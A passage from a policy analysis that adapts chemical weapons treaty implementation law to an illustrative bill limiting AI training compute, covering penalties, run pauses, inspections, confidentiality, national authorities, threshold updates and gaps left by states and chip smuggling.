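The 702,000 chip-hours needed to reach the limit would cost about $2.1 million at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. The maximum civil penalty of $100,000 in the American chemical weapons law would add less than 5 per cent to that cost. The illustrative law sets company fines as a percentage of worldwide turnover, with a fixed minimum because a start-up may have no turnover.

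Punishment after the event is also less useful for AI than for chemical weapons. Both OPCW kits make any chemical weapon forfeit to the state, which then destroys it. A court could order a company to delete an illegal model, but nobody could prove that no copy remained. The bill makes it an offence to knowingly run, sell or pass on a model that someone trained illegally after the law took effect. That would keep the model out of ordinary business, though it would not deter a thief or a hostile government.

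Officials therefore need to act before the run is finished. The 2010 kit lets them seize a suspected chemical weapons plant and stop all work there except safety and security. The AI version lets them pause a run and preserve its logs and saved copies. A judge must confirm the order within 72 hours because a false alarm is expensive. At the same rental price, leaving 2,000 chips idle for three days would waste about $430,000.

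The OPCW's clause on conduct abroad covers people but not companies. The bill follows the British Act by including companies incorporated in the country, and adds the subsidiaries they control. The bill needs this wider reach because, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out, a machine's location does not determine who uses it.

Suppose a French developer rents 2,000 chips from an American company whose data centre is in a country with no AI law. If France and the United States have both passed the bill, the developer must report the run to the French government and the chip owner must report the chip-hours to the US government. Inspectors can't enter the data centre because the host country has no law, but both governments still know about the run, and each can punish the company under its jurisdiction. If the chip owner and the developer both come from countries without a law,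 nobody has to report the run.

The two governments also need permission to compare their figures. The 2010 kit allows authorities to give states that have a reciprocity agreement information on quantities, uses and the people involved, if those states promise to use it only for similar purposes. The bill copies this clause almost word for word. Without it, the confidentiality rules might stop the French authority from asking whether the American figure matched the developer's report.

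### Inspectors and trade secrets

The bill copies the 2010 kit's rules on presumed consent and warrants. Refusing consent is not in itself an offence, but it is an offence to obstruct the inspectors once the judge has issued the warrant.

National laws offer some useful refinements. Australia's chemical weapons law (Australian Government, 1994) has separate warrants for national compliance, international compliance and challenge inspections. It also allows warrants by telephone or other electronic means for criminal searches. A treaty that gave inspectors access within 24 hours would need a similar procedure for inspection warrants, since a judge may not be at work when the request arrives. Canada's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* has a section on privileged information. A similar section would matter at a data centre where law firms and hospitals store files on the same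 machines.

At the site, inspectors would check the chips' serial numbers against the register, and electricity use and logs against the reported runs. Automatic monitoring could help, but Ansari's review suggests that a law should not depend on it yet. H100s already have counters that record operations, but these were designed for finding faults, and someone with access to the chip's basic software could tamper with them. Secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use.

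Ansari also describes software that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Even at that accuracy, most of its flags could be wrong. Suppose the National Authority screens 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are AI training, and the software misclassifies 5 per cent of training jobs and 5 per cent of other jobs. It would correctly flag 95 training jobs and wrongly flag 495 others. The 95 per cent figure also comes from tests in which nobody was trying to fool the software. Under the bill, officials can ask the owner to explain a flagged job, but they need other evidence to get a criminal warrant.

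Confidentiality is a greater problem than in a chemical plant. Scher and colleagues would require a developer to give the international body access to all its training code and data before any run above 10²² FLOP. They would forbid inspectors to remove storage devices or data, but the same article would require governments to hand over saved copies of the model on request, including the finished one. A thief could then steal many companies' models by breaking into one organization.

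The bill lets inspectors test the model on the developer's premises and requires every copy to stay there. Other governments would have to trust results from machines that the developer controls, so inspectors could bring their own test questions and rerun part of the training to check that it gives the reported result. This is slower than sending a copy abroad, and a clever developer might still deceive the inspectors. But companies would have a strong reason to resist a law that sent their most valuable property to another country.

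For other information, the 2010 kit lets companies decide what is confidential. Officials may disclose information marked confidential without the company's consent only to carry out the treaty, enforce the law or deal with a public emergency. The bill keeps this rule, except that a company may not mark the number of operations in a run as confidential, because the public could not otherwise tell whether the government was applying the limit. The bill also borrows the American right to compensation from the government if an international inspector leaks a secret.

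### The National Authority and existing powers

India's chemical weapons bill, on Indian Kanoon, lists the National Authority's tasks: collecting data, checking that declarations are accurate and complete, negotiating facility agreements, coordinating inspections and protecting confidential information. It also requires companies to register before they do anything the treaty covers. An AI authority would have the same tasks but would need engineers who could judge whether a developer's estimate was plausible. It would also be busier than most chemical authorities. The United States alone has 5,427 data centres, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Many have no large AI cluster, but the authority would have to find out which ones do.

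The authority's independence matters as much as its size. The 2010 kit leaves the authority's powers and budget to regulations, so a minister who disliked the treaty could weaken it without asking parliament. The illustrative bill puts the main powers in the statute and requires a yearly report listing licences, refusals, inspections and penalties. A small country could share engineers with its neighbours, but each country would still need its own officials to issue orders and bring cases.

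Some governments already have part of what the bill would create. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). In the United States, a rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress, none of them law by 4 December. Each would create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR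 Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. A legislature could add a limit on training to any of these systems faster than it could create a new office.

### Keeping the limit up to date

Both OPCW kits let a national law either refer to the treaty's schedules or copy them into an annex that a minister can amend. The 2010 kit also defines the Convention as including amendments that "are, or will become, binding" on the state. A parliament that adopts this wording makes clear that a reference to the treaty means the current version.

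The illustrative bill uses the same phrase for the training limits, and a delay in lowering them would make them much less effective. If training methods improve at the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that would take 16 unregistered chips five years to train today would take them 20 months after one year, less than seven months after two years and 23 days after four. More than half of the CWC's members had not updated Schedule 1 after five years. If they were as slow to lower an AI limit, by the fifth year 10²⁴ operations would produce a model about as capable as one that takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations now.

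An automatic link still has to give people fair notice of a change. Canada's Act partly addresses this by requiring publication of treaty amendments. The bill requires the government to publish a new limit at once and makes it binding in criminal cases seven days later. In that week, 2,000 chips could complete about half of a training run at the old limit, but officials could use their power to pause the run. Where the constitution does not allow an automatic link, the minister would have 30 days to set the new limit by regulation, which parliament could annul.

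The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP cannot serve as the treaty limit. The EU uses it to identify models that need extra safety checks, and Ansari cites researchers who want to raise it to 10²⁶ as the leading developers use more compute. A limit meant to keep dangerous abilities out of reach would have to fall as training methods improve, because the same abilities would take less compute. If a government used one figure for both purposes, pressure to reduce paperwork for ordinary companies could raise it and weaken the ban.

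### Would a few states without laws matter?

Computing power is much more concentrated than the chemical industry. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including domestically made chips. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new compute reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. Figures for China may be too low. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because much about them is not public.

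If the United States and China both passed the bill, it would cover roughly four-fifths of the world's AI compute. That might be enough for the largest training runs, since few other countries have the data centres to compete.

A country with only a thousandth of the world's compute, however, could pass a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two days. Stanford HAI puts the world's total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If countries' shares since 2022 apply to that total, countries other than the United States and China have about 3.1 million, enough for more than 1,500 clusters of 2,000 chips. The total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so these countries may gain chips even while their share shrinks.

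Inspecting only the biggest sites would not solve this, because most AI compute is elsewhere. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 of the largest AI data centres, some still under construction in July 2026, account for about 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute.

Basing the law's reach on ownership is a better way to close the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A bill that applied to American companies wherever they operate would cover their foreign data centres, even in a country with no law of its own. This may soon matter more, because American technology companies are considering moving some of their computing abroad, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want to attract it, according to AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center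 Struggle and the Gulf Offer*. American law would have much less power over chips owned by a local company.

Smuggling is harder to deal with because the owner is trying to hide. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference does not prove smuggling, since countries often record the same trade differently. Epoch AI estimates more broadly that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle figure of 660,000 would be enough for 330 clusters of 2,000 chips.

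A country without a law would therefore matter if it had a few thousand chips under local ownership, or if traders could easily send chips through it to another country. Most of the countries with no chemical weapons law probably meet neither condition today. An AI treaty body could start with those that meet at least one, and ask the chip makers' home governments to withhold new shipments until each passes a law.
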